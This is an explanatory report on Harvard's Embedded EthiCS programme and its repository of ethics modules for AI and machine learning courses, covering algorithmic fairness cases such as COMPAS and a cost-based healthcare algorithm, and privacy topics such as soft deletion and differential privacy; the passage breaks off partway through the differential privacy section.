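# The Harvard Embedded EthiCS module repository and its AI and machine learning modules

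## What does the repository contain, and how is a module made?

Embedded EthiCS is a Harvard University programme, begun in 2017, in which philosophers teach short ethics sessions in computer science courses. Each module takes one or two class meetings, addresses an ethical issue raised by the course's technical material, and usually includes a reading and an assignment. The programme publishes write-ups of many modules in a free online repository so that teachers elsewhere can use them. Many of these entries come from courses in artificial intelligence and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from examples instead of having programmers write them.

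The idea came out of two Harvard electives, "Privacy and Technology" and "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges". Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, report that students wanted more teaching of this kind, and that the teachers kept seeing people who cared about ethics forget it once they had a system to design. A 2023 slide deck by Grosz, also titled *Embedded EthiCS*, reproduces an exercise from the Intelligent Systems course. Students imagined themselves on the "money team" of a social media company that had just signed a fitness advertiser, and listed five features of a user's profile for the targeting algorithm to use. The wording doesn't mention ethics, and a student could easily fill in the list without asking whether the company should use those data at all.

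Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, developed the programme in response, as the Harvard Gazette reported in 2019. They wanted ethics to become a habit, and thought a single course that interrupts a technical degree was a poor way to form one. Spreading modules across the curriculum shows students how widely the problems occur, gives them repeated practice at arguing about them, and teaches them that such arguing is part of the job. Grosz and colleagues concede that no one module will do much alone, but they expect the effect to compound. Surveys taken after individual sessions cannot test this hypothesis. A 2023 column in The Harvard Crimson welcomed the programme but argued that Harvard should add to it, for instance with computer science classes for policy students and seminars that bring engineers and social scientists together.

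### From topic to graded assignment

To start a module, a professor and an Embedded EthiCS fellow look for something already in the syllabus that raises an ethical problem. The fellow is a philosophy doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, called a "teaching assistant" in early documents. *Embedded EthiCS*, the 2019 journal version of the programme's paper, gives an example from a programming languages course. The students had studied techniques for verifying that a program behaves as its specification requires. In the module, they then considered ethical specifications, which would help keep a program's behaviour morally acceptable.

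The fellow then prepares the class and designs the assignment and a way to assess it. Much of this happens in the teaching lab, a weekly meeting where fellows and faculty develop modules together. Philosophers arrive worried about their technical knowledge, and computer scientists about their knowledge of ethics. The programme's founders say the technical barrier is lower than many philosophers expect, but that fellows without a computing background need money and help to acquire one.

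The fellow leads the class, ideally with the professor in the room. Short exercises take up much of the time, because students are meant to practise spotting a problem, reasoning about it and defending a position. The assignment should count towards the course grade, even if only slightly. Grosz and colleagues think students see both the grade and the professor's presence as signs that the material belongs to the course.

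The form of the assignment depends on the course. The assignment for *Bias in Machine Learning* (Pope, 2024) was three questions in a quiz for a data science class with about 250 students in the room and 85 online. The assignment for *Bias in Machine Learning Design* (Pope, 2024) was about a fictional drug trial and appeared in the section on broader impacts that the machine learning course always includes in its problem sets.

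All this typically takes the professor about three hours, according to the journal version of *Embedded EthiCS*. The fellow spends much longer, working 14 to 20 hours a week on three or four modules a term. Over 13 teaching weeks, that would be about 45 to 90 hours per module. The programme costs computer science departments little, mainly because somebody else pays the philosophy fellow. A fellow can manage more modules when fewer are new and more material already exists, which is the practical reason to keep a repository.

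### Inside an entry

Each repository entry describes one module as a fellow taught it in a given course and year. The standard template has four blocks. "Overview" identifies the course, topic, author and semester, and summarises the module. "Goals" sets out what students should be able to do afterwards and the philosophical questions they will face. "Materials" covers concepts and readings, and "Implementation" has the class agenda, a sample activity, the assignment and "Lessons Learned". Authors use notes in the right-hand margin to explain their choices or suggest alternatives.

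Two features of the overview make the entries easier to reuse. Authors mark each tag [CS] or [phil], so a teacher can start from a technical or philosophical subject. In the "Connection to Course Material" field, they explain why the ethical issue belongs in that course.

Susan Kennedy's module *Privacy in Context* is a good example of a filled-in template. She taught it in fall 2020 in CS 249r, a course on tiny machine learning, which means running models on small sensors and other devices that draw very little power. Her tags include the computing topic "embedded ML" and the philosophical topics "privacy" and "autonomy". Under "Connection to Course Material" she matches the course's applications, such as voice assistants and the detection of irregular heartbeats, with similar devices for students to evaluate.

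The marginal note beside that field explains the choice of topic. These devices mostly keep the data they collect instead of sending it to a central server, so people tend to think of them as good for privacy. Kennedy saw a chance to look beyond the usual worry about hackers. A small, discreet sensor can go almost anywhere, and the people near it may have no real opportunity to consent.

Kennedy's framework comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who treats privacy as "contextual integrity". On this view, every setting has norms about who may pass which information to whom and on what terms, and a new device violates privacy when it disrupts those norms. Kennedy assigned a chapter by Nissenbaum and a short article by Michael Zimmer about a public dataset that Emil Kirkegaard made from the dating site OkCupid. Kennedy notes that Nissenbaum's account can explain why so many people think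 the dataset violated privacy, while a simple division between public and private cannot.

The class worked through three cases: video monitoring that detects falls among elderly people, health wearables used by the insurer John Hancock, and Amazon employees reviewing recordings from Alexa. For each, the fellow explained the norms of the setting and how the device might break them. Students then considered whether the breach could be justified because the device served the purposes of the setting better, promoted autonomy, improved power relations, or distributed burdens and benefits fairly. They voted in an online poll on which consideration had helped most, and the fellow used the result to start the discussion.

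For the assignment, students wrote a paragraph about the device they were building as their final project. The devices ranged from car counters to snoring detectors. Students who thought their device might violate privacy could defend it on the four grounds from class, and those who thought it did not had to show that it didn't violate the norms of its setting.

Kennedy reports under "Lessons Learned" that 100% of students found the class interesting and relevant, but this figure is worth little because she doesn't give the number of respondents. Her practical remarks are more useful to another teacher. She says that the polls got a hesitant class talking, that an explicit link to the technical content seemed to raise engagement, and that classes of more than 40 should do the exercise in small groups. Even this entry has a few margin cells that contain only the template's placeholder text.

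### The CS 50 variant

Full-group discussion is difficult in CS 50, Harvard's large introductory course, so it needs a different arrangement. The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* reported in November 2025 that philosophers and the teaching team had added short ethics explainers and reflection questions to the problem sets. One set, on building a website, included a note about accessibility under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In another, on filtering images and recovering files, students considered why somebody might need to blur an image, then described a situation in which recovering data could violate someone's privacy and how to do the work responsibly. This format reaches everybody who does the homework, but it lacks the live argument that an ordinary module is built around.

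The CS 50 entry by Cochran (2023), in *Cultivating Moral Imagination with Value Sensitive Design*, describes an earlier set-up from spring 2022. William Cochran ran mini-modules during class in four weeks, then a longer session that prepared students for ethics questions in the write-up of their final projects. In the first week, he added "ethics" to the course's three existing standards for judging code (correctness, design and style).

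A later mini-module asked students to choose a data structure for a voice assistant that often failed to recognise users with accents. The quickest remedy was to record snippets of speech for human reviewers, and the students had to decide how to store them. A linked list, a simple chain of items, is quick to build. A trie, a tree in which entries with the same beginning share a branch, takes longer, so people with accents would struggle with the product for longer. Cochran's note adds that tries are better for privacy because they split speech into syllables. That seems to overstate the privacy benefit, since a program can normally recover whole entries by following a trie's branches. Still, the exercise adds an ethical trade-off to a decision that students were already making on technical grounds.

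### The AI entries

In machine learning, the *label* is the quantity that developers train a model to predict. Often nobody has recorded the quantity they care about, so they use a *proxy variable*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The healthcare system in Pope's two modules used the cost of patients' care as the label, as a proxy for their need for care.

The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly flags. If 200 borrowers would repay their loans and a bank's system marks 30 of them as likely defaulters, the rate is 15%. Because the rate is a share of the borrowers who would repay, it can differ a great deal from the share of the bank's warnings that turn out to be wrong.

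CS 181, the main machine learning course, appears repeatedly in the repository with different topics. *Machine Learning, Policing, and Discrimination* (Embedded EthiCS, 2023) is the entry for the 2019–20 version, and the following year's entry (Embedded EthiCS, 2023) covers the difference between accuracy and fairness. Elsewhere in the repository, *Bias and Stereotypes in Word-Embedding software* (Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines gender stereotypes in the numerical representations that language software uses for words. *Facial Recognition* (Donohue, 2023) uses contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.

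Some entries are more polished than others. Some older ones are plain numbered lists, and *Interpretability and Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2023) and *Repository Entry for CS 189* (Vredenburgh, 2023) still open with a reminder to label the module "under development". The table dates modules by the year they were taught, because the current copies of most files date from October 2023. For one undated module, it relies on Explore AI Ethics, a website that listed the entries online on 1 March 2020.

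| Course | Taught | Author | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 236, Economics and Computer Science | 2017–18 | Vredenburgh | Interpretability and explanation |
| CS 189, Autonomous Robot Systems | 2018–19 | Vredenburgh | Robots and work |
| CS 287, Natural Language Processing | Spring 2019 | Acosta-Navas | Bias and stereotypes in word embeddings |
| CS 181, Machine Learning | Online by March 2020 | Vredenburgh, as listed by Explore AI Ethics | Discrimination and machine learning |
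| CS 181, Machine Learning | 2019–20 | Acosta-Navas, for Embedded EthiCS | Machine learning, policing and discrimination |
| CS 249r, Tiny Machine Learning | Fall 2020 | Kennedy | Privacy in context |
| CS 181, Machine Learning | 2020–21 | Grant, for Embedded EthiCS | Discrimination; accuracy and fairness |
| CS 283, Advanced Computer Vision | Fall 2021 | Donohue | Facial recognition |
| CS 109A, Data Science | Fall 2022 | Pope | Bias in machine learning |
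| CS 181, Machine Learning | Spring 2023 | Pope | Bias in machine learning design |

Embedded EthiCS has posted at least ten more entries from AI-related courses. Lasater-Guttmann wrote three in 2021–22, for CS 181, CS 187 (computational linguistics) and AC 295 (deep learning on text). Wells wrote one for CS 182, the general AI course, in the same year, and Donohue wrote one for CS 184 (reinforcement learning) in 2022–23. AI for Social Impact has two, by Dishaw and Pope. The others are a robotics entry by Grant (2023, in *S20 Repository Entries*), an earlier data science entry by Miller and Larsen, and an entry by Gabor for a seminar on programming languages for AI.

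### Size, currency and licence

The programme started with four courses and one fellow in spring 2017. By spring 2023, according to Grosz, it was running in 11 or 12 courses each semester and had reached 47 distinct courses and about 9,500 students. By then, postdoctoral fellows were delivering the modules alongside faculty. At three or four modules per fellow, a semester of that size needs three or four fellows.

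Matthew Kopec, the programme's director, told the Harvard Gazette in November 2025 that Grosz and Simmons had once worked hard to convince professors to give up class time. He said that since ChatGPT's release, demand has been greater than the programme can meet.

Grosz also counts 125 modules delivered by spring 2023. That total includes a module each time a course repeats it, even if no one writes a new repository entry, so it doesn't measure the size of the repository. Explore AI Ethics found 15 entries online in March 2020.

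The most recently taught AI module in the repository is Pope's for CS 181, from spring 2023, which Embedded EthiCS posted in February 2024. His CS 109A entry followed in March 2024. Searches found no later entries. Teaching has continued, though, and the modules the Gazette described in 2025 covered deepfakes, a self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the responsibilities of chatbot companies.

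Explore AI Ethics lists the modules under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, if they credit the source. A third-party copy of the programme's team page, Embedded EthiCS's *Bringing ethical reasoning into the computer science curriculum*, lists the same licence for the whole site "except where otherwise noted". A teacher who borrows a module should therefore check its entry for different terms, and will still need to obtain readings such as Nissenbaum's chapter separately.

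## How do the modules teach fairness and automated decision-making?

CS 181, Harvard's main machine learning course, has had an ethics module since the programme's pilot, and successive fellows have built it around different technical problems. The pilot module covered conflicting definitions of fairness. By 2023, the module covered how to choose the label a model predicts, which developers must do before they can measure fairness.

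### Two definitions that conflict

The pilot class started with an employer whose hiring procedure produced results that correlated with applicants' race. The procedure had a sound business rationale, but it was also a product of historical injustice. *Embedded EthiCS* describes students judging the case under two kinds of theory. Under anti-classification theories, it is wrong to sort people by a characteristic such as race. Under anti-subordination theories, practices that keep a disadvantaged group down are wrong even if the decision-maker never considers race.

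Students then applied the distinction to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness and Recidivism Prediction* (Spradley, 2023) sets out the dispute that followed. The journalists objected that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that two people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

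Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a tool can rarely satisfy both sides. Their theorem covers any method of giving people scores that are supposed to be probabilities. A "positive" is someone who has the property in question, such as a defendant whom the police will arrest again. The three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% are positives, and likewise for every other score.
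- **Balance for the negative class.** Negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Positives have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates (the same share of positives). Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its negatives and *y* the average score of its positives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

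An example invented for this report shows a closely related result for yes-or-no flags. Each group has 100 people. Precision is the share of flagged people who are actually positive, and the hit rate is the share of actually positive people whom the system flags.

| | True positives | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 20% (10 of 50) |
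| Group B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 5% (4 of 80) |

The same share of flags is correct in both groups, and the system finds the same share of positives in each. Yet it is four times as likely to flag a case that is actually negative in group A. Group A has more positives, so the same precision produces more wrong flags there, and these are spread over fewer negatives.

The flags aren't calibrated scores, because 20% of unflagged people in group A are positives, compared with only 5% in group B. If the system instead gave flagged people a score of 80%, and unflagged people a score of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, it would be calibrated. But true negatives would then have an average score of 32% in group A and about 9% in group B, so balance for the negative class would fail, as it must under the theorem.

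Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over the others, and they note that the same limits apply to human decision-makers. Choosing among the conditions is therefore a moral decision, and the theories of discrimination are meant to inform it. For the pilot's assignment, students had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce disadvantage to protected groups while producing good results in the labour market, and defend their choices.

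Students need to be able to work with error rates and calibration to follow this material. Spradley taught COMPAS in CS 109A, the introductory data science course, and didn't review these ideas because the class had just covered them. Some students couldn't apply them to a new argument, so she planned to spend longer on the statistics next time. Her assignment was itself a good remedy, since students used ProPublica's published data to build three models that left out race and related variables in different ways, then compared the false positive rates for each racial group.

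She also polled students on whether, as a judge before a trial, they would rely on their own judgment or an algorithm's risk assessment, and then on which they would choose as the detainee. A year later, in *Injustice Ex(tra) Machina*, Miller Larsen (2023) had CS 109A students write the ethical warnings for a COMPAS "model card", a short document explaining a model's proper use and limits. Miller Larsen cautions that adjusting a threshold to be fairer to one group can make it less fair to another, and that teaching the COMPAS data carelessly can reinforce racial stereotypes.

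### Accurate data about an unjust world

By spring 2020, CS 181 students were discussing PredPol, software that predicts where and when crimes will happen. It used no information about individuals, which its developers presented as a safeguard against profiling. In the assigned reading, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm on drug arrests recorded by police in Oakland. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread evenly across the city, but according to Embedded EthiCS's summary of the paper, the algorithm kept directing officers to low-income neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Latino. If officers then make more arrests in those places, the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

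*Machine Learning and Discrimination* covers the technical idea of sampling bias and the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means that a facially neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In the class slides, Acosta-Navas offers a moral test that can cover both. A procedure wrongfully discriminates against a group if it treats members less favourably than members of another group, if group membership is part of the explanation, and if nothing else morally justifies the difference.

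Students voted on whether PredPol could discriminate wrongfully, and then on whether a parody that predicts white-collar crime from past financial offences could. The parody was meant to show that similar methods can do different harm depending on whom they target and how society already treats those people. Many students struggled to see the point, and the entry suggests explaining it more or using a realistic case.

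Lyndal Grant opened the 2021 version of *Discrimination* with a puzzle about hiring at Google. If people who start programming young make better engineers, and boys tend to start earlier than girls, would it be discriminatory to consider starting age? Students needed to understand features and correlations to see the problem, since a model can disadvantage women without using sex as an input. They had read part of an article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on how discrimination enters at each stage of machine learning, from defining the target to choosing the features.

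Grant distinguished two explanations of why discrimination is wrong. Discrimination may be procedurally unfair, because the decision relies on morally irrelevant characteristics, or substantively unfair, because it adds to a pattern in which some groups hold the worst positions in society. The class looked at a map of where Amazon offered same-day delivery in Boston and considered whether removing group membership from the data prevents discrimination. For the assignment, students had to argue for or against the view that Amazon's way of choosing neighbourhoods was wrongful, and describe a case in which treating people according to their group seems acceptable.

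The last part of the session was about the slogan "garbage in, garbage out". In her slides, Grant separates data that misrepresent the world from data that accurately represent an unjust one. Better measurement can fix only the first problem. Her example of the second is a workplace so hostile to minority employees that they perform worse there. A recruiting tool could predict this correctly, but rejecting minority applicants because of that prediction would still seem unfair. This example is a stronger challenge to a machine learning class than PredPol, because a student can't answer it by asking for a more accurate model.

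### When cost stands in for need

The next two versions of the CS 181 module used an algorithm that predicts healthcare costs, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, 2019). Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the patient for it.

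The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it would have passed Northpointe's test because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score). But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. For the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the lower costs reflect barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

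To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors hadn't closed this gap, since 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

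Relabelling, or training the model to predict something else, worked much better. The researchers built new models from the hospital's data, none of which used race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The health model was only modestly worse at finding expensive patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for those picked by the cost model. The gap between the 26.7% and the simulation's 46.5% doesn't measure how much bias remains, because the two figures come from different exercises.

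In *Moral Responsibility in Development* (2022), Lasater-Guttmann put students who had just spent a month on prediction problems in the developers' place. The students first chose a way to approximate healthcare need and tried to foresee the consequences. Next they decided what the company should do with the predictions and what would count as success or failure. They learned that the real system had failed only after making these decisions. They then drew a causal chain back from the failure and looked for points where somebody could have acted differently.

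Students used the chain to separate two kinds of responsibility. *Moral and professional responsibility in computing*, a later Embedded EthiCS adaptation, describes backward-looking responsibility as holding people accountable for what has happened and forward-looking responsibility as taking charge of what should happen next. A developer may deserve little blame for a reasonable choice but still have a duty to fix the result. For homework, students drew a chain for another harmful system and wrote two alternative decisions for each morally relevant choice.

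Lasater-Guttmann advises teachers to explain why the company used cost as the label, because students contested this choice more than anything else. Obermeyer and colleagues provide much of the explanation: saving money was one of the programme's aims, insurance claims record costs well, and most of the industry used the same label.

Pope kept the case in 2023 but moved the emphasis from responsibility to design. This version is the closest of all to the ordinary work of the course. Before hearing what went wrong, students considered whether insurance claims, electronic health records, or social conditions such as housing and education would help predict need. Richer data might improve the prediction but intrude further on patients' privacy. The problem set then applied the method to the fictional drug trial. Students compared possible predictors and regression models, taking uncertainty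 into account, and looked for confounding factors in how the trial recruited its participants.

### Why is the result unfair?

In *Algorithmic (Un)fairness*, Gibert made the main question of the fall 2021 CS 109A module what is wrong with the healthcare algorithm. Most people who hear about the algorithm agree that something is wrong, but it is harder to say what. Students had to find reasons on both sides without stating their own view, because the subject was sensitive and the class was large.

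Gibert then introduced luck egalitarianism, the view that an inequality is fair if and only if it results from free choice instead of luck. Patients don't choose to face discrimination or poor access to care, so a luck egalitarian can readily explain why the scores are unfair. But health depends partly on choices, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the effects of choice from those of luck.

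Gibert used the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's article "What Is the Point of Equality?" to press the objection that some inequalities call for compensation even if people's free choices produced them. In the accompanying slides, *Unfairness in ML Algorithms*, Gibert (2021) mentions people in socially important roles and goods that promote democracy, solidarity and respect, with healthcare as a possible example. If that is right, a patient whose illness is partly self-inflicted still has a claim to care. The algorithm would then be unfair because it gives less help to equally sick people, and nobody would need to investigate how they became sick.

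In the quiz afterwards, students imagined an insurer using the same scores to set premiums, with higher charges for higher risk, and wrote two ethical questions about it. The error that had kept Black patients out of a care programme would now lower their premiums, and relabelling the model to predict illness could raise them, so whether a label is fair depends on how people use the prediction. Pope kept this question the following year and added one about how relabelling can reduce bias.

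### Dividing up the benefits

Fairness can also conflict with the total amount of good a system does. *Ethical Reasoning in AI for Social Impact*, Dishaw's module for a mainly graduate course on that subject (CS 288), used a project on preventing drug abuse. Social workers often put young people into small groups to encourage better habits in one another, but heavy users can instead draw others into drug use. The project used AI to choose the groups.

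Students compared two ways of dividing ten people, three of whom were heavy users. Each number below is one person's probability of being a non-user at the end.

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Distribute | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 4.8 |

"Isolate" puts the heavy users together, and "Distribute" gives each group one of them. Aggregation, which adds up everyone's prospects, favours Isolate by 1.5 recoveries. Dishaw contrasts this with pairwise comparison, in which students weigh one person's claim against another's without adding claims together.

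Comparing the size of individual losses pairwise produces a tie between Isolate and Distribute, because the largest loss is 0.4 either way. Under Isolate, one heavy user loses 0.4 and the other two lose 0.3 each, while under Distribute, four light users lose 0.4 each and the other three lose 0.3. To prefer Distribute, students need the further principle that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is worse off. Heavy users have no chance under Isolate, whereas every light user keeps at least an even chance under Distribute. A teacher borrowing the exercise should probably make that principle explicit.

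One group of students proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of recovery and only then maximising the total. Their rule selects Distribute if the minimum is 0.3, but neither option qualifies if it is higher, so the designers would have to justify the minimum they choose.

The second case raised doubts about whether a project's goal was worth pursuing. A project in Los Angeles used AI to schedule security staff to deter fare evasion on public transport. John Rawls's duty of fair play gives a reason to support the project, since passengers who don't pay take advantage of those who do. Tommie Shelby replies that people may not owe this kind of cooperation to a society that treats them unjustly enough. Students applied the discussion to their own project proposals, which had to include a statement about possible harms and unequal benefits.

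### From a risk score to a decision

In *Thinking Responsibly About AI Systems*, Wells built the fall 2021 module for CS 182, the general AI course, around the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the government of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses. When somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. The tool searches county records and gives the screener a risk score.

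Wells distinguished negative responsibility, which concerns blame after something goes wrong, from positive responsibility, which means staying aware of how one's decisions affect people. Students listed everyone the tool might affect and assessed the effects in terms of benefits and harms, respect, and justice. They then looked for technical choices in the data, design, and deployment that could change those effects. Finally, they considered whether anyone should build such a tool.

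Pope (2022) used the same steps a year later in *Designing Responsible AI* and showed how the county had revised the system. The first version used public benefit records, among other sources, and predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years and whether the child would be removed from home. The second version dropped the benefit records and the prediction of another report. It also screened out low-risk calls and screened in high-risk ones by default, though staff could override it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates this version to December 2018.

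Allegheny County still uses the tool. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, and says that the score supports professional judgment without replacing it. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates something narrower, the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Removal is a proxy for serious harm, much as cost was a proxy for need, and it depends partly on what officials decide after the call.

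Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the algorithm. When they disagreed with it, they said that it relied too much on history and didn't account for the context. A class that examines only the model, and not how staff respond to it, could therefore overestimate both the harm and the good it does.

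Pope's second case, Hello Baby, offers support to new parents in the same county instead of waiting for an allegation. In a sample of 13,155 births, the model put 662 in the top-priority tier, and these included 54% of the children later removed from home. The slides also give an accuracy of 92.4%. This must measure something other than the share of families classified correctly at that cut-off, because the other figures imply at most 662 mistakes, or an accuracy of at least 95%. Asking students what it measures would be a useful exercise.

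A more recent module, in "Planning and Learning Methods in AI", dealt with a machine that acts without waiting for a human decision. In San Francisco in 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The car tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible response to a crash, but she was still in its path and it dragged her 20 feet, injuring her further. Pope told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that he had presented the crash as a cautionary tale and as a design problem for cases where a collision is unavoidable. Students discussed how to prepare a system for unpredictable situations, and what that means for its training and learning models.

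## How do the modules teach privacy and content moderation?

The privacy modules cover how long people's records last, who can read them, and what they reveal about people who never disclosed that information. The healthcare and child welfare cases, by contrast, were disputes about how an institution should use records it already held.

### Deleting a record in CS 165

Students in CS 165, an upper-level course on data systems, spend the semester building a column-based database. This kind of database stores all the names together, all the ages together, and so on, whereas a row-based database stores everything about one person together, such as their name, age and postcode. Storing data by column speeds up many analyses, because a program calculating the average age can read only the ages.

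Deleting Ana's record is harder. The system has to find her entry in every column, and removing those entries at once would mean rewriting long stretches of other people's data. So it marks her entries as deleted, leaves them out of query results, and removes them later. Gibert points out in *Data Privacy* that this "soft" deletion may reduce users' control over their personal data. Someone who deletes a record and sees it vanish could reasonably think it is gone, while the company still has it.

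Google was a natural case for the fall 2021 module because it uses both kinds of storage. The two differ less than they seem to, since many row-based systems also mark a record for deletion first and remove it later. Users' privacy depends on how long the data remain and who can still read them, and engineers have some control over both.

Gibert gave the class four accounts of privacy: solitude, secrecy, limited access and control. The exercises used only the last two. The first two are weaker because a patient talking to a doctor is not alone and is giving up a secret, but the conversation is still private. Limited access means that other people can't readily get at a person or her information, and control means that she decides who can. Soft deletion can satisfy the limited access account without satisfying the control account. If nobody can open Ana's marked record, access to it is limited,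 but the company hasn't yet complied with her request to remove it.

The module then asked why privacy is valuable. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself and extrinsic value if it is good for what it brings about. Gibert covered arguments that privacy has both, and named four things it does:

- It promotes liberty of action, because people do things in private that they would avoid under observation.
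- It protects people from harm and from others' power over them.
- It makes intimate and trusting relationships possible, partly because people can choose what to tell whom.
- It supports democratic ideals, for example by protecting people who hold dissenting opinions.

The class also discussed feminist critiques of privacy, a tradition that includes the objection that a private home can hide abuse.

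About 25 students, in groups of four or five, applied all this to Google. They judged how far its privacy policy protected limited access and control, and how far its practices interfered with the four functions. Then they proposed improvements and considered who would bear the costs. For the assignment, they repeated the analysis on a fact sheet about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The assignment questions don't mention deletion. This seems a missed opportunity, because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, and a teacher could ask whether soft-deleting a record satisfies that right.

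Under "Lessons Learned", Gibert says that students found the four functions particularly useful. Gibert also says that modules work better when students think about their own lives, such as what they would stop doing if they had no privacy. Gibert suggests an alternative version about the *right* to privacy, which students may find easier to grasp, although the teacher would also have to introduce moral rights.

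A module for CS 51, a programming course that emphasises elegant code, has a weaker link to the course's technical content. In *Privacy vs. Perfection*, Lasater-Guttmann (2023) had students play a start-up developer, a salesperson for a tracking company, or a privacy watchdog, and argue about three products that monitor a site's visitors or its software. Students were uncomfortable with the role-play at first, but it soon worked well. Lasater-Guttmann still recommends tying the module more directly to the course, perhaps with a case where one of the products would have exposed a flaw that students had already studied.

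### What other people's data reveal

Deletion and access controls protect information that a company collects better than information that it infers. CS 265, a graduate course on big data systems, has addressed this problem since the pilot, when students considered whether an unforeseen inference from someone's public data violates that person's privacy. *Embedded EthiCS* reports that the pilot module also explained why consent notices and anonymisation fail for some flows of information.

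In the spring 2019 version of *Electronic Privacy and Big Data Systems*, Acosta-Navas used three cases. The first was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook users' data to try to influence how people voted. Most people quickly object to this, and the class had to say exactly what was wrong with it. The second was a Facebook programme that analysed users' posts and ranked their risk of suicide. Because this programme was meant to help, students could no longer just object to the company's motives. They voted anonymously on whether it is permissible to collect and analyse people's data without consent to benefit them, and defended their answers.

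Acosta-Navas then explained the disagreement with a distinction between rights and interests. If privacy is an interest, a person's other interests can outweigh it, including her interest in staying alive, so a good enough chance of preventing her suicide could justify intruding on her privacy. If privacy is a right, benefiting her isn't enough, and Facebook would need her consent or a reason strong enough to override that right. Students who agree on all the facts about the programme can therefore still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

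The poll question makes the programme look slightly easier to justify than it is, because it is worded as if the person whose data Facebook analyses is the one who benefits. The system has to read many people's posts to find the few who are at risk, so someone who treats privacy as an interest still has to weigh the loss of privacy for everyone else.

The third case was facial recognition software and sexual orientation. The class used it to discuss two problems with consent, both discussed in Helen Nissenbaum's work. The "transparency paradox" is that a privacy notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long for people to read, while a short one leaves out what they need to know. The "tyranny of the minority" is that a few people who volunteer information can make it possible to infer the same thing about many who didn't. If enough people post both their photograph and their orientation,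 a model can guess the orientation of someone who posted only a photograph, so choosing not to disclose it gives that person little protection.

A year later, *Electronic Privacy and Big Data Systems* (Acosta-Navas, 2020) replaced this case with phone apps that trace contacts during an epidemic. The change was timely. It moved the argument from a person's own good to the common good and raised the question of whether an emergency can override a right to privacy. But it also dropped the case that best fitted the course's concern with inference. Students were very interested in contact tracing, and Acosta-Navas would give it more time. Activities ran long on Zoom and the final discussion had to be cut short, so she advises reducing the content by 10–15% online and having someone watch the chat.

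### When the mathematics works and privacy still fails

CS 208, "Applied Privacy for Data Science", teaches a technical answer to some of these worries. *Differential privacy* is a property of a method for publishing statistics. The method adds random noise so that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

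Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, a result that has a 20% chance without Ana's data has at most about a 22% chance with it.

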